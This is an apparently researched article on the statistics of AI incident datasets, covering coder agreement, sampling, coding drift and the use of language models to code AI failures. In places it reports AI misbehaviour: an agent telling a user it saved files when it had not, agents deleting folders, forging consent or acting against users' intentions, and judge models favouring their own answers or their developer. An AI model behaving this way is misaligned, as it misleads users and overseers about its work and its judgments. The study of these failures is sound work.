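The calculation assumes that the three coders are equally good, make unrelated errors, and have the same average and spread of scores. It also treats QWK as a correlation, but applying the definition of QWK directly under the same assumptions gives 4r ÷ (3 + r), which is also 0.76. The result is approximate because the most disputed posts were discussed, so their scores may not be simple averages.

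So Opus did about as well on these posts as another expert would have. This is a good result for a coder that can read 183,420 posts, but it isn't evidence that the model is better than the experts. Roughly the same correction applies to MIT's pilot, where an equally good third reviewer should score about 0.63 on EU risk level rather than 0.56, and about 0.38 on severity rather than 0.31.

The choice of posts probably raised all the Observatory's figures. A sample that mixes clear examples of scheming with clearly irrelevant posts has a wide spread of scores, which raises the disagreement expected by chance and therefore the QWK. In normal operation, more than 99% of the posts that Opus scores fall below the pass mark, and the important decisions are between a 4 and a 5. Two coders could agree well on the 52 posts and still disagree about most of the borderline ones.

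### Comparing the model with one person at a time

A simple way to avoid the problem with averages is to compare the model with each person separately. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) does this for a program that searches the AIID for incidents relevant to a question. One question was about injuries and damage involving autonomous vehicles, and the other was about chatbots that encourage self-harm or fail to discourage it. For each incident, the model and three or four people judged whether it involved the right subject and the right kind of harm. An incident was a full match only if both were right.

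| Pairs compared | Autonomous vehicles | Chatbots and self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| Two people, full match | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| The model and a person, full match | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Two people, right kind of harm | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| The model and a person, right kind of harm | 0.51 | 0.83 |

The figures are average kappas, which correct for chance as QWK does but ignore the order of the labels. The model agreed with people more than they agreed with each other on full matches, but much less on the kind of harm in the vehicle incidents. A good score on the final decision can therefore hide a weakness in one of the judgements behind it, and that weakness could matter more for another question.

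Mengesha and colleagues call the exercise a sanity check. They used one small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and ran it once. One person's full-match labels for the chatbot incidents agreed perfectly with the model's, which made the researchers suspect this person had seen the model's answers. They plotted the result but don't rely on it.

In the blind test in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, the model's labels overlapped more with each human coder's (76% and 81%) than the two coders' labels did with each other (66%).

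Human coders make slips and have their own habits, so a model that makes fewer slips will agree with each coder more than the coders agree with each other. But the model may also share the coders' errors. If the model and the coders all take a headline about a "rogue AI" at face value, they will agree closely and all be wrong. The agreement figures are the same in both cases, so someone has to check a few cases against better evidence, such as a court record or a company's logs.

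### What a perfect score can prove

Small tests are especially weak evidence about rare errors. If a model wrongly flags a share p of irrelevant posts, the chance that it flags none of n such posts is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when p is roughly 3/n, so 3/n is the approximate 95% upper bound on the error rate when a test finds no errors. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) sorts AI failures into six classes. A second engineer, who hadn't seen the labels, classified 20 of the incidents and agreed with the author on every one. The paper describes this as strong evidence that the classes are unambiguous. By the rule of three, however, the two could still disagree on up to about 15% of incidents in general, assuming the 20 were a random sample.

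The 6% limit for the Observatory's test comes from the same rule and assumes that all 52 posts were irrelevant. Some were examples of scheming, so the true limit is higher. Showing that the false positive rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 irrelevant posts with no errors.

Having people code a random sample of the flagged posts measures precision directly and takes much less work. Suppose two experts read 200 of the Observatory's 895 flagged posts and agree that 160 are real. Precision is then about 80%, with a plausible range of 74% to 85%. This method doesn't require an estimate of the false positive rate, and the experts read only posts that affect the published total.

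Precision doesn't measure how many incidents the model missed, so the experts would also have to read some of the roughly 182,500 screened posts that scored below 5. Suppose they read 1,000 at random and find one real incident. The best estimate is that the model missed about 180, which would make its recall about 80%. But the same result is consistent with the model having missed anywhere from about five incidents to about 1,000, so its recall could be between 41% and 99%. The experts would learn more by reading extra posts that scored 3 or 4, where most of the missed incidents probably are, and weighting the results to reflect how many posts received each score.

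### Sampling from the machine's own categories

Political scientists developed this approach to study wars and diplomacy. King and Lowe (2003), in *An Automated Information Extraction Tool for International Conflict Data*, tested a commercial program that sorted the first sentences of Reuters stories into 157 types of event. The program had extracted about 45,000 events from stories about the former Yugoslavia, including 10,605 neutral comments, 35 threats of military attack and four apologies. A random sample of 1,000 of these events would have contained over 200 neutral comments and probably no apologies.

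King and Lowe drew five sentences at random from each of the program's categories, or all of them if a category had fewer than five. They added 25 sentences that the program could not categorise, for a total of 711. Eight graduate students coded these sentences, checked each other's work and discussed disagreements until everyone was convinced.

The shares of correct labels in such a sample don't directly show how well the program detects each type of event. In *Some statistical methods for evaluating information extraction systems*, Lowe and King call the assumption that they do "reasonable-sounding but wrong". If four of the five sentences in the "threat" category are real threats, the program is usually right when it reports a threat (precision). But other threats may be in the wrong categories, so this result doesn't show what share of all threats the program finds (recall).

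Bayes's theorem converts one into the other. With M as the machine's category and T as the true one:

P(M given T) = P(T given M) × P(M) ÷ P(T)

The human coders' labels are used to estimate P(T given M), the chance that a sentence in one of the program's categories truly belongs to a given type. The program's output gives P(M), the share of all events that it puts in each category. Multiplying the two for each category and adding the results gives P(T), the share of each true type. This weights each small sample by the size of the category it came from.

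The method is weak when categories differ greatly in size. If 1% of the sentences the program coded as neutral comments were really threats, it would have missed 106 threats, three times as many as it reported. A sample of five of those sentences would have a 95% chance of containing no threats. King and Lowe's averages over many categories are therefore more trustworthy than a recall figure for any single rare type. A team using the method on AI incidents should take a much larger sample from the material the program rejects.

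King and Lowe concluded that the program was about as good as people, except that it recognised only 23% of the sentences that contained no event, whereas three undergraduates recognised between 92% and 100%. This didn't worry King and Lowe, because few Reuters stories lack an event and the false events seemed unrelated to how much conflict there was. But almost everything a filter for AI incidents reads is irrelevant. If 10 of 1,000 news events were real incidents, a filter that recognised only 23% of the rest as irrelevant would let through about 760 false positives.

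### When the human coders are wrong

The undergraduates' other results show how unreliable people can be. They had the program's full documentation and coded the same 711 sentences.

| Share of events coded correctly | Program | Student 1 | Student 2 | Student 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 157 detailed types, each type counting equally | 26% | 32% | 23% | 26% |
| Broad types, each type counting equally | 55% | 55% | 39% | 48% |
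| 157 detailed types, common types counting more | 52% | 48% | 35% | 42% |

The students put only a quarter to a third of events in the right one of 157 types. King and Lowe expected people to do worse over a longer period because the work is tedious. The phrase "as good as human coders" in the paper's full title therefore describes a program that got the type wrong for most events.

The students and the program also both tended to code very hostile events as slightly less hostile than they were. King and Lowe could detect this bias only because their gold standard came from eight other people who had checked each other's work. If the students' labels had been the gold standard, much of the program's bias would have gone undetected.

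A gold standard made by two people may therefore need testing itself, for example by estimating how closely it would match the average of another pair of equally good coders. The Spearman-Brown formula, which is standard in psychology, gives the expected correlation as 2r ÷ (1 + r), provided that the coders' errors are unrelated. For the Observatory's experts, with r = 0.70, this is a respectable 0.82. For MIT's severity ratings, with r = 0.31, it is only 0.47, so another two reviewers might well have produced a quite different standard. By the same formula, MIT would need about nine reviewers per incident for its severity standard to correlate at 0.8 with that of another panel of the same size, though extra reviewers wouldn't fill a gap in the codebook.

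Discussing ratings may work better than averaging them, because one reviewer can point out a sentence the other missed. But discussion can also let the more confident reviewer decide, and the consensus label doesn't show which happened. Publishing each reviewer's original ratings alongside the consensus would let readers see which cases were disputed.

### When a model can replace a person

Because people disagree, even an expert may be unable to meet a fixed standard such as "90% correct". Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose testing instead whether a model matches a group of human coders at least as well as a member of that group does. The test requires at least three people and between 50 and 100 items.

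Calderon and colleagues leave out one expert at a time and compare both the model and that expert with the remaining experts. Suppose three experts score a post 5, 5 and 3, and the model scores it 5. With the third expert left out, the model matches the other two exactly, while the third expert is two points away, so the model does better on this post. With the first expert left out, the two tie because both gave a 5. Calderon and colleagues repeat this for every post and every expert, then use a statistical test to decide which experts the model does at least as well as. The model passes if these make up at least half of the experts.

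The test lets a model pass even if it is somewhat worse than the human coders it replaces, because a model costs less than a person. This allowance is largest, at 20 percentage points, when the coders are experts. It is reasonable for many studies, but a dataset that governments cite may need a smaller one.

Calderon and colleagues tried six models across ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed the test, though sometimes only with examples in the prompt. Results also varied within datasets. When assessing photographs of skin lesions, all the models that could process images passed the test for questions about colour but struggled with questions about shape. A model that passes when judging whether something is an incident would therefore need a separate test for judging how severe it was.

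*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method for projects in which different people label different items. Each item needs at least three human labels. Researchers replace one of them with the model's label and check whether disagreement rises by more than a set margin, which is 10% by default. About 100 items are often enough.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models, including recent ones such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra, on 20 datasets. Models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations (35%), or 95 (47%) when each model used its best prompt. Success depended mainly on the task. On one dataset about loneliness, every model failed even though people agreed with each other at 0.90. A task that is clear to people may therefore still be hard for a model.

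Omar and colleagues also checked the test on images with known correct labels. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This is reassuring, but passing means only that a model preserves what people agree on. When people barely agree, even a model that answers at random can pass, so the researchers recommend using the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2.

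MIT's severity ratings, at 0.31, are above that threshold, and the Observatory's scores are well above it. But neither team can run the test with its existing labels, because each used only two reviewers. The Observatory would need about 200 more human scores to have three for each of 100 posts. A purely random sample of 100 screened posts would include, on average, less than one that scored 5 or more. The Observatory would therefore have to sample separately from the flagged posts and the near misses, as King and Lowe did with apologies and threats, and report the result for each group.

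## Keeping the coding constant over time

The number of incidents in a dataset can double in a year even if AI fails no more often than before. The count can change when the dataset's makers replace the language model that codes the incidents, add a label to the codebook, or reword a definition. It can also change when the sources do, for example when more newspapers publish online or more users post screenshots. A rising count can also mean that AI is failing more often, which is how most readers interpret it.

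Suppose a can of bear spray burst in the same warehouse every December. In 2023, a dataset misses the accident because its software reads only the first sentence of each story. In 2024, a language model reads the whole story and records it. In 2025, the dataset's makers exclude machines whose autonomy is unclear, which excludes the accident. In 2026, they reverse that rule and add a local newspaper, whose late story about the safety investigation is counted as a second incident. The yearly counts are 0, 1, 0 and 2, although the same accident happened once each year.

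Coder drift is a change over time in how the same material would be coded. People drift as they tire or get used to a codebook. A fixed version of a language model has the advantage of doing neither, but its supplier may update or withdraw it, and many labels can then shift on the same day.

### A longer source list and a new collector

GDELT's list of news sources grew as more of the world's press went online, so its count of protests could rise in countries where people protested no more than before. GDELT publishes the total number of events it records, which lets users divide protests by all events and study the share. This corrects for the growth in sources only if the new sources report protests in the same proportion as the old ones. If the new sources are local papers that cover every small march, the share will rise as well.

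The Global Terrorism Database, run by a research centre at the University of Maryland, is a well-known example of a dataset whose collection method changed. Several teams gathered its data in turn, and the university's own team took over at the end of 2011. That team began using software to find relevant stories in a much larger pool of news, while people still coded the attacks. The database lists about 5,000 attacks for 2011 and about 8,500 for 2012.

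In 2014, the political scientist Robert Pape and colleagues argued in the Washington Post that the new method made the later figures hard to compare with the earlier ones. The database's makers accepted that the method explained part of the jump but maintained that terrorism had also increased. They warn users in their codebook about the break at the start of 2012. Such a dispute is hard to settle unless both methods have covered the same months.

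### AIM's new coder

AIM went through a similar change in November 2024, when the OECD replaced an older machine-learning system with language models. The OECD's *Event Registry data* describes the older system, which judged one sentence at a time. It found the names in each sentence and estimated whether the sentence described an AI incident involving a given pair of them, such as Tesla and Autopilot. Another model then assigned the type of harm from that sentence and the next two. This system could easily miss a story that names the product in one paragraph and describes the injury in another.

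The codebook changed too. The older definition of an incident covered harm, potential harm and "deviations from expected performance", whereas the current one requires actual harm. The older codebook also treated even a simple statistical credit score as AI. The sources may have changed as well. The older documentation refers to English articles, but seven of the 15 articles in AIM's entry on the Observatory's March study have Greek headlines.

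The OECD reported that the older system detected incidents with 89% precision and 90% recall, but its F1 score for classifying the type of harm was only 0.57. The current methodology page gives no scores for the language models. Without a test of both systems on the same articles, outsiders can't tell how much the switch altered the counts.

The OECD's remedy is to re-code older entries with its new method. In September 2025, its methodology page described these entries as "currently being retrospectively annotated", and the same sentence was still there in December 2026. Either the work has taken more than a year or nobody has updated the page. The page doesn't explain how users can tell which method produced an older entry.

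Re-coding may also leave out incidents that the older system missed. The OECD's wording suggests that re-coding covers only incidents and hazards that AIM had already collected. If so, the language models can remove old false positives but can't add the missed incidents. Suppose the older system flagged 100 events in a month and was as accurate on real news as in its test. Then 89 of those events would be real, and the system would have missed about 10 others. Perfect re-coding would leave 89 incidents, while a perfect coder starting from that month's news would find 99. Incidents would therefore appear to rise by 11% between two identical months, one before the switch and one after. The error could be larger, because the system may have missed more in ordinary news than in the examples chosen for its test.

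AIM seems to have kept changing since the switch. The two labels missing from its published method, "complementary information" and "beneficial use", matter for trends because an event moved to either label may leave the count. The OECD was already using "beneficial use" in July 2026, and an AIM entry from that month has a field for severity. Most of the newest entries in the AIM list at the end of October give the AI system's level of autonomy, but the newest entries in the early December list have no field for severity or autonomy.

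These changes may affect only what the website displays. A dated list of changes to models, prompts and labels would show whether the coding changed too, and the OECD could produce one with very little effort.

### MIT's planned re-coding

The MIT tracker is in a better position because the AIID keeps the reports behind each incident, so the new model MIT plans to use can read them all. Once one model with one prompt has labelled every incident, a change of coder can't create a trend in the labels.

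However, the re-coding will change figures that others have already cited. Time's article on which harms were rising used the earlier labels, and some of its trends may look different under the new ones. MIT should keep both sets of labels and publish how many incidents from each year changed category. If the changes are concentrated in recent years, the old coder's labeling partly caused the old trends.

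MIT is changing the model and the prompt together, so comparing old and new labels won't show which change caused a difference. MIT could separate the effects with two extra runs, one using the current model, Claude Sonnet 4, with the new prompt and the other using the new model with the old prompt. The AIID has only about 1,600 incidents, so this would be a modest amount of work, but it is possible only while Anthropic still offers Sonnet 4.

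Even a single model may code reports from different years inconsistently. Its training data may include later coverage of a famous accident from 2018, such as the results of an investigation, but nothing about an accident from last week. The model could then use facts from its training data to fill gaps in old reports but leave the same gaps in new ones.

### What repeated runs can show

Both MIT and the Observatory measured self-consistency, which is how often a model gives the same label when run again on the same text. MIT ran eight models three times on each of the ten incidents in its pilot. Averaged over the five taxonomies, self-consistency ranged from 69% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Claude Opus 4.6. For the Observatory, Shaffer Shane and colleagues tested nine models and found values between 0.81 and 0.98, with Opus 4.6 again the most consistent.

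The two ranges aren't comparable because MIT reports how often a model repeated its rating, while the Observatory uses QWK, which barely penalises a change from 5 to 6.

Neither test can detect drift between versions of a model, because each run uses the same version. If one model flags the same 80 of 1,000 reports on every run and its replacement always flags the same 120, both are perfectly self-consistent, but the switch raises the count by 50%. A less consistent model could give a better trend if it were never replaced and the kinds of report stayed the same, because its random errors would be about as common from year to year.

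Repeated runs on one text also don't show whether a model codes different texts about the same event consistently. On October 30, 2026, AIM added an incident about an "AI-driven" theft of $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. On the same day, it added a hazard about Elon Musk's reaction to the theft, whose explanation attributes the theft to human attackers "with no AI involvement". The two entries are presumably based on different articles. Their accounts of the theft can't both be right, but each label might well stay the same on every run.

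In *Replication for Language Models* (2024), the political scientists Barrie, Palmer and Spirling gave language models and crowd workers the same annotation tasks repeatedly over many months. The models could be very accurate, but their performance often varied too much between repetitions. In many cases, researchers could no longer run an earlier analysis at all. The paper recommends open models that researchers can store and run themselves, because a supplier cannot withdraw those copies.

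Storing a model keeps its version constant, but a change of prompt can still change the labels. *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, by Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2024), proposes rewording a prompt many times without changing its meaning and measuring how well the resulting labels agree. This test would be useful for AIM, whose codebook has gained at least two labels. If such rewording changes the monthly count by 10%, then a 10% rise after the OECD edits its prompt is weak evidence of a real increase.

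An open model frozen in 2024 would code less accurately than a current one, and by 2030 it would be poor at coding stories about products released after its training. A dataset's makers can use a better model for the published labels and run the frozen one alongside it to check the trend.

### Three published rises

The table shows how far the published evidence rules out changes in the coder, the codebook and the sources as explanations for three widely cited increases. All three could still reflect a real increase in failures.

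| Possible explanation | OECD: 92 incidents a month in 2022, 324 in 2025 | Observatory: 65 in the first month of its study, 319 in the last | Observatory: 158 in June 2026, 306 in July |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different coder | Not ruled out | Ruled out | Not ruled out |
| A different codebook | Not ruled out | Ruled out | Not ruled out |
| Different sources | Not ruled out | Partly ruled out | Not ruled out |

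The OECD's monthly figure rose 3.5-fold in three years. Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* gives a similar average for 2025, about 330 a month. The coder and codebook changed partway through this period, in November 2024, so the 2022 figure comes from the older system unless the OECD has since re-coded it.

A comparison with the AIID suggests that the switch wasn't the main cause. According to Booth, incidents in the AIID rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and the total for 2025 had passed that of 2024 by October. Three years of 50% growth would multiply a count by 3.4, close to AIM's 3.5. People, not language models, select the AIID's incidents, so AIM's new coder can't have affected them. But both datasets draw on the same press, so a surge of reporting on AI would raise both counts.

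The OECD concedes much of this. At a conference in Singapore in January 2026, it reported that the number of incidents was rising while their share of all the AI-related events it detected remained stable. If the share was stable while incidents rose 3.5-fold, the number of AI-related events also rose about 3.5-fold. By the end of October, the OECD was stating on its website that incidents had "actually gone down as a share of all AI news".

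The share falls when newspapers print more stories about AI companies' stock prices, even if just as many people come to harm. It can also fall if the OECD moves events from "incident" to "complementary information". If the share is stable, AIM's data can't separate growth in harm from growth in coverage. AI could still have become more dangerous, because three and a half times as many incidents would hurt more people.

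The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* largely avoids this difficulty by dividing the coverage into 14 themes and comparing their shares. The OECD's claims here are about "proportional media coverage", and its data can support them. But shares sum to 100%, so if deepfake stories double, the share for privacy will fall even if AI violates people's privacy as often as before.

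Comparisons over time can also mislead when the counts cover different things. AIM's running total, which includes hazards as well as incidents, grew by about 850 between the lists whose newest entries date from October 31 and December 2, 2026. The 2025 figure of 324 a month covers only incidents, so the difference between the two does not by itself show another sharp rise.

The sources may soon change again. In September 2026, OpenAI published six reports of unexpected or unauthorized behaviour by its models during training or evaluation, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. OpenAI also promised to disclose such cases more systematically. If it does, journalists will have more cases to report, and news-based counts will rise because the company has become more open.

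### The fivefold rise on X

The Observatory's study gives much better evidence about its coder. Shaffer Shane and colleagues used one model and one prompt to score all five months of posts, so a new model or a reworded definition can't explain the rise from 65 incidents to 319. But an unchanged coder can still make more mistakes when the posts become harder to judge.

The researchers compared the rise in incidents with two baselines to check whether people were simply posting more. Posts that passed the first screening grew by a factor of 1.7, and posts combining AI with a negative reaction grew by a factor of 1.3, from 151,683 to 192,479. Incidents rose almost threefold relative to the screened posts. The paper gives two figures for the rise relative to the negative posts, 4.2 and 3.5, but its monthly totals give 3.9. The 4.2 seems to come from dividing rounded percentages, and the 3.5 from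 daily ratios.

These comparisons make it unlikely that general chatter about AI caused the whole rise, but neither baseline closely matches the people who report incidents. Fewer than 1% of the screened posts led to a recorded incident. If the number of developers using coding agents tripled while everyone else on X talked about AI as much as before, incidents would rise far faster than either baseline, even if the agents were no worse.

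The paper also reports a p-value of about 5 in a trillion for the difference between the first and last months, which makes a chance fluctuation in the daily counts a poor explanation. The p-value doesn't help distinguish between more misbehaviour, more users and a greater willingness to post, since all three would produce an equally small one.

A breakdown of the count makes the difficulty clearer:

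reported incidents = sessions × misbehaviour per session × share that users post × share that the pipeline records

Suppose the number of sessions grew 2.5-fold, misbehaviour per session grew 1.4-fold, users became 1.4 times as likely to post about it, and the pipeline stayed the same. Reported incidents would rise 4.9-fold, as the study found. The same rise would occur if the number of sessions grew 4.9-fold and nothing else changed. The models have become less reliable only in the first case. Both are changes in the world that matter for public safety, but they call for different responses.

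Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that the rise may be linked to more scheming, because of changes in the models' propensities or wider use of agents, but that it "could also point to more attention and reporting". A study could help narrow this down by following a fixed group of developers who were already posting about coding agents in October and counting only their incidents in later months. This would hold the sources roughly constant, but the same developers might still use agents more often, and only the AI companies could supply the number of sessions.

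### June and July 2026

The Observatory's July figures received wide coverage because they were almost double June's. *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives the exact numbers, a later 30-day count and an earlier peak. The table combines these with the study's figures and converts the counts to daily rates.

| Period | Incidents | Incidents per day |
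|---|---|---|
| October 12 to November 12, 2025 | 65 | 2.0 |
| February 9 to March 12, 2026 | 319 | 10.0 |
| Peak in March 2026 | Not given | 10.5 |
| June 2026 | 158 | 5.3 |
| July 2026 | 306 | 9.9 |
| 30 days to August 7, 2026 | 338 | 11.3 |

July's rate was slightly lower than the rate in the study's last month, so most of the near-doubling in July was a recovery from a low June. The new record in early August was only about 8% above the March peak. Incidents had risen about fivefold since the autumn, and nearly all of that increase had happened by March. A reader who combined the fivefold rise to March with the near-doubling in July could easily mistake the total for a tenfold increase.

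The fall between March and June needs explaining as much as the rise does. Agents may have behaved better, or users may have grown bored with posting about them. The Observatory may also have changed its model, prompt or search terms as it turned a research project into a regular service. Neither IT之家 nor The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) names the model that scored the posts or gives the number of posts screened, so readers can't tell from either report which explanation is right.

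The News International reports that the researchers caution that their figures are incomplete because they depend on posts on X. According to Eastern Eye, software developers posted most of the cases, and an incident can enter the database only if somebody notices it, recognises its significance and reports it publicly. The Observatory therefore expects its totals to be too low.

A count that is always too low by the same proportion still gives a correct trend. If the proportion changes, the trend is distorted, and publicity about the Observatory may change it. Newspapers covered the study at the end of March and the July figures at the end of August. A developer who reads that agents forge their users' consent may look more closely at the next odd log and post a screenshot, so later monthly figures may partly reflect publicity about earlier ones.

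### Joining two series with a bridge sample

When a dataset's makers have to change their coder, they can have the old and new coders label the same material, called a bridge sample. Suppose the sample is 1,000 reports, and the old coder flags 80 as incidents while the new one flags 120. The factor for converting old counts to new ones is then 120 ÷ 80 = 1.5.

If the old coder found 400 incidents in the last month before the switch and the new coder found 660 in the next, the raw series rises by 65%. Multiplying the old figure by 1.5 gives 600, which reduces the rise to 10%. The factor makes the two months comparable but doesn't show which coder is more accurate.

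It is also only an estimate, and its precision depends on how much the coders overlap. Suppose they agree on 70 reports, while the old coder alone flags 10 and the new coder alone flags 50. The standard error of the factor's logarithm is

√((10 + 50) ÷ (80 × 120)) = 0.079

This gives a 95% range of about 1.28 to 1.75 for the factor. The old month's 400 incidents would be between 514 and 701 under the new coder, so the change to 660 could be anything from a fall of 6% to a rise of 28%. Each further switch adds error. After three switches with bridge samples like this one, the true combined factor could be from about 24% below the estimate to 31% above it.

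A single conversion factor fails when the coders differ more on some kinds of incident than on others and the mix of incidents changes over time. Suppose that, in the bridge sample, both coders flag 40 deepfakes, but the old coder flags 40 failures by AI agents and the new one flags 80. The right factors are 1 for deepfakes and 2 for agent failures, while the single factor for the whole sample is 120/80, or 1.5. The table applies these factors to two months that only the old coder has labelled.

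| Month | Deepfakes | Agent failures | Total × 1.5 | Total with separate factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 360 | 40 | 600 | 440 |
| Late | 100 | 300 | 600 | 700 |

The total appears unchanged between the two months with the single factor, but rises by 59% with separate factors. This problem is likely in AI incident data, because agents have spread quickly and older systems had few examples of agent failures to learn from.

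Multiplication is also the wrong correction if the new coder's extra flags are false positives. Suppose that in a month with 1,000 reports, the old coder correctly flags all 80 real incidents and nothing else, while the new one flags the same 80 plus 40 of the 920 irrelevant reports. The new count is 1.5 times the old one, but that ratio won't hold in other months, because the number of extra flags depends on the number of irrelevant reports, not the number of incidents. If only 20 of 1,000 reports were real incidents, the new coder would flag about 63, or 3.1 times the old count. If 200 were, it would flag about 235, or 1.2 times the old count. Multiplying the old counts by 1.5 would give 30 and 300, which is too low for the first month and too high for the second.

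A bridge sample should include reports from every year of the series and enough reports in each important category to estimate a separate factor for each. It should also include reports that the old coder rejected, because the new coder might accept some of them. AIM would need to draw its sample from all AI-tagged events, not just from the incidents and hazards it published. The Observatory would need more than 1,000 posts, because so few of its screened posts score 5 or more.

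The sample also has to go through the merging step. If the new coder's 40 extra flags are all follow-up stories about incidents the old coder had already found, the number of reports rises by half, but the number of incidents should stay the same. Multiplying the incident count for each year before the switch by 1.5 would then add incidents that never happened.

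## When AI systems code the failures of AI systems

A language model coding traffic accidents could make nearly all the errors described so far. AI incident data raise a further concern because the coder is the same kind of system as the one whose failures it codes, and the same company often made both.

Using AI systems to code AI failures raises four concerns. A model may judge its own output or its developer too leniently. Models from different developers may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that the coding is correct. A model may overlook the part of a report that describes what caused the failure. AI may also have written some of the text the model reads. The evidence is much stronger for some of these concerns than for others, and a remedy for one may not help with the rest.

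### Where the roles overlap

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored all of the Observatory's screened posts. At least a dozen of the incidents that Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe involve Claude. One involves Opus 4.6 itself, which told a user that it had saved files when it hadn't. The prompt included an instruction to record the product and company in each post, so the Observatory could count incidents by developer, but the paper doesn't report that count.

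Opus 4.6 may also have done the "manual" review that split the Claude deletions into six incidents, in which case the model added five incidents to its own developer's record.

In MIT's pilot, Opus 4.6 did best with the revised prompt, but it had also proposed the revisions after reading every model's reasoning about EU risk levels. A model may follow instructions more reliably when it has worded them itself. That can't fully explain the result, because Opus and Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, were already the two strongest candidates with the original prompt. MIT could test for this effect by having Kimi write its own clarifications and checking whether Opus still does best.

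OpenAI's models filter, label and summarise the news for AIM, including news about OpenAI. AIM marks each entry's summary and explanation as "[AI generated]".

The overlap is most direct in a smaller collection from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions. METR used an AI agent to search public documents, and it found 24 of the cases. Of these, 21 come from reports that Anthropic published about its own models, including seven from the report on Claude Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 also graded the incidents, including those seven. METR uses four tiers of severity, and the model decides only where an incident falls within its tier, which limits the effect of a lenient grade. Anthropic's large share of the list reflects how much the company discloses and isn't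 evidence that its agents behave worse than others.

### Preferring one's own answers

In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that language models acting as judges rated their own news summaries above those of other models. Models that were better at recognising their own writing favoured it more strongly.

A judge may prefer its own answer simply because that answer is better, so later studies tried to control for quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) used three outside models as a reference for each answer's quality. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) pointed out that a judge that couldn't answer a question itself may also be unable to recognise a wrong answer, and may vote for its own largely by guessing. They therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with an equally wrong one from another model. If the judge votes for the replacement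 just as often, it isn't favouring itself.

Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier sets of experiments with this control. On average, the judges' uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. But some self-preference was left after the correction. On one dataset, Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, gave its own inferior answers an average 43.5% probability of being better, and 22.9 percentage points of that remained.

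Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, found a clearer tendency for recent models to favour their own answers. Eight models each answered 620 questions from doctors, then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model wrote them. The researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven. The difference ranged from 0.32 places for a Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

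Incident coders score reports individually rather than ranking them against each other, and the same study's results for scores are much less clear. Four models scored their own answers at least 0.3 points higher than the other models did, on a scale from 0 to 5. Claude Opus 5 was almost neutral, at 0.02 points higher, and GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower. These figures also include each model's general strictness, so a model that gives low scores to every answer will appear hard on itself.

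*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested for self-preference without differences in writing style. Ten models each picked 20 story elements from a list of 200 prewritten sentences, then rated one another's selections. Self-preference disappeared after the researchers controlled for quality and strictness and excluded two models whose scores hardly varied. It returned when they added labels. Labeling a selection "your own" instead of another model's raised its score by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, whether or not the label was true.

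In the medical study, by contrast, showing the models' names slightly reduced self-preference. One possible reason is that a model may not recognise a product name as its own, whereas "your own" is unambiguous. The two studies also suggest two separate biases, one towards familiar writing and one towards anything labelled as the judge's own.

The bias towards familiar writing seems to extend to text from other models in the same family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four developers judge pairs of answers that the judging model had not written. An answer received 6.7 percentage points more support from a judge in the same family than from judges in other families. Text from a judge's own family was also easier for it to predict, and accounting for this reduced the family effect by 61%.

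Most news stories contain little text by the AI system they describe, so this bias should matter least for AIM and the AIID. It could matter more for the Observatory's posts, because their screenshots often include the agent's explanation or apology. Opus 4.6 may be more likely than another model to accept Claude's account of why it deleted a folder, because the account resembles Opus's own writing, but nobody has tested this.

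### Protecting one's own developer

No published study seems to have measured how a model rates harm or assigns blame in an AI incident when the report names its own developer. The closest is *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026), which gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies and asked questions such as whether the story was accurate and how it reflected on the company's management. Other models then scored the answers from 1 to 5 for how favourable they were. The researchers estimated how much more favourably each company's models answered about their own company, allowing for differences between models, stories and questions.

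| Company | Estimated favouritism (1 is the maximum) | Equivalent on the five-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | About 0.6 points |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | About 0.3 points |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | About 0.2 points |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | About 0.1 points |
| Alibaba, Meta, Google | Between −0.011 and 0.004 | No clear effect |

Favouritism is real but small in models from Anthropic and OpenAI, the companies whose models code the incident datasets. At each of the four companies whose models showed favouritism, the newest model tested showed the least or tied for the least.

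Finke and Casper searched the models' answers for expressions of doubt that a story was genuine. The search flagged 22% of Anthropic models' answers about Anthropic and 9% of their answers about other companies. The Observatory also uses an Anthropic model to judge whether posts are credible, and its rubric lowers the score of those that aren't. If that model is more likely to doubt posts about Claude, it would give some genuine ones a 4 instead of a 5. However, the search was crude, and some of the doubts were about events after the models' training ended.

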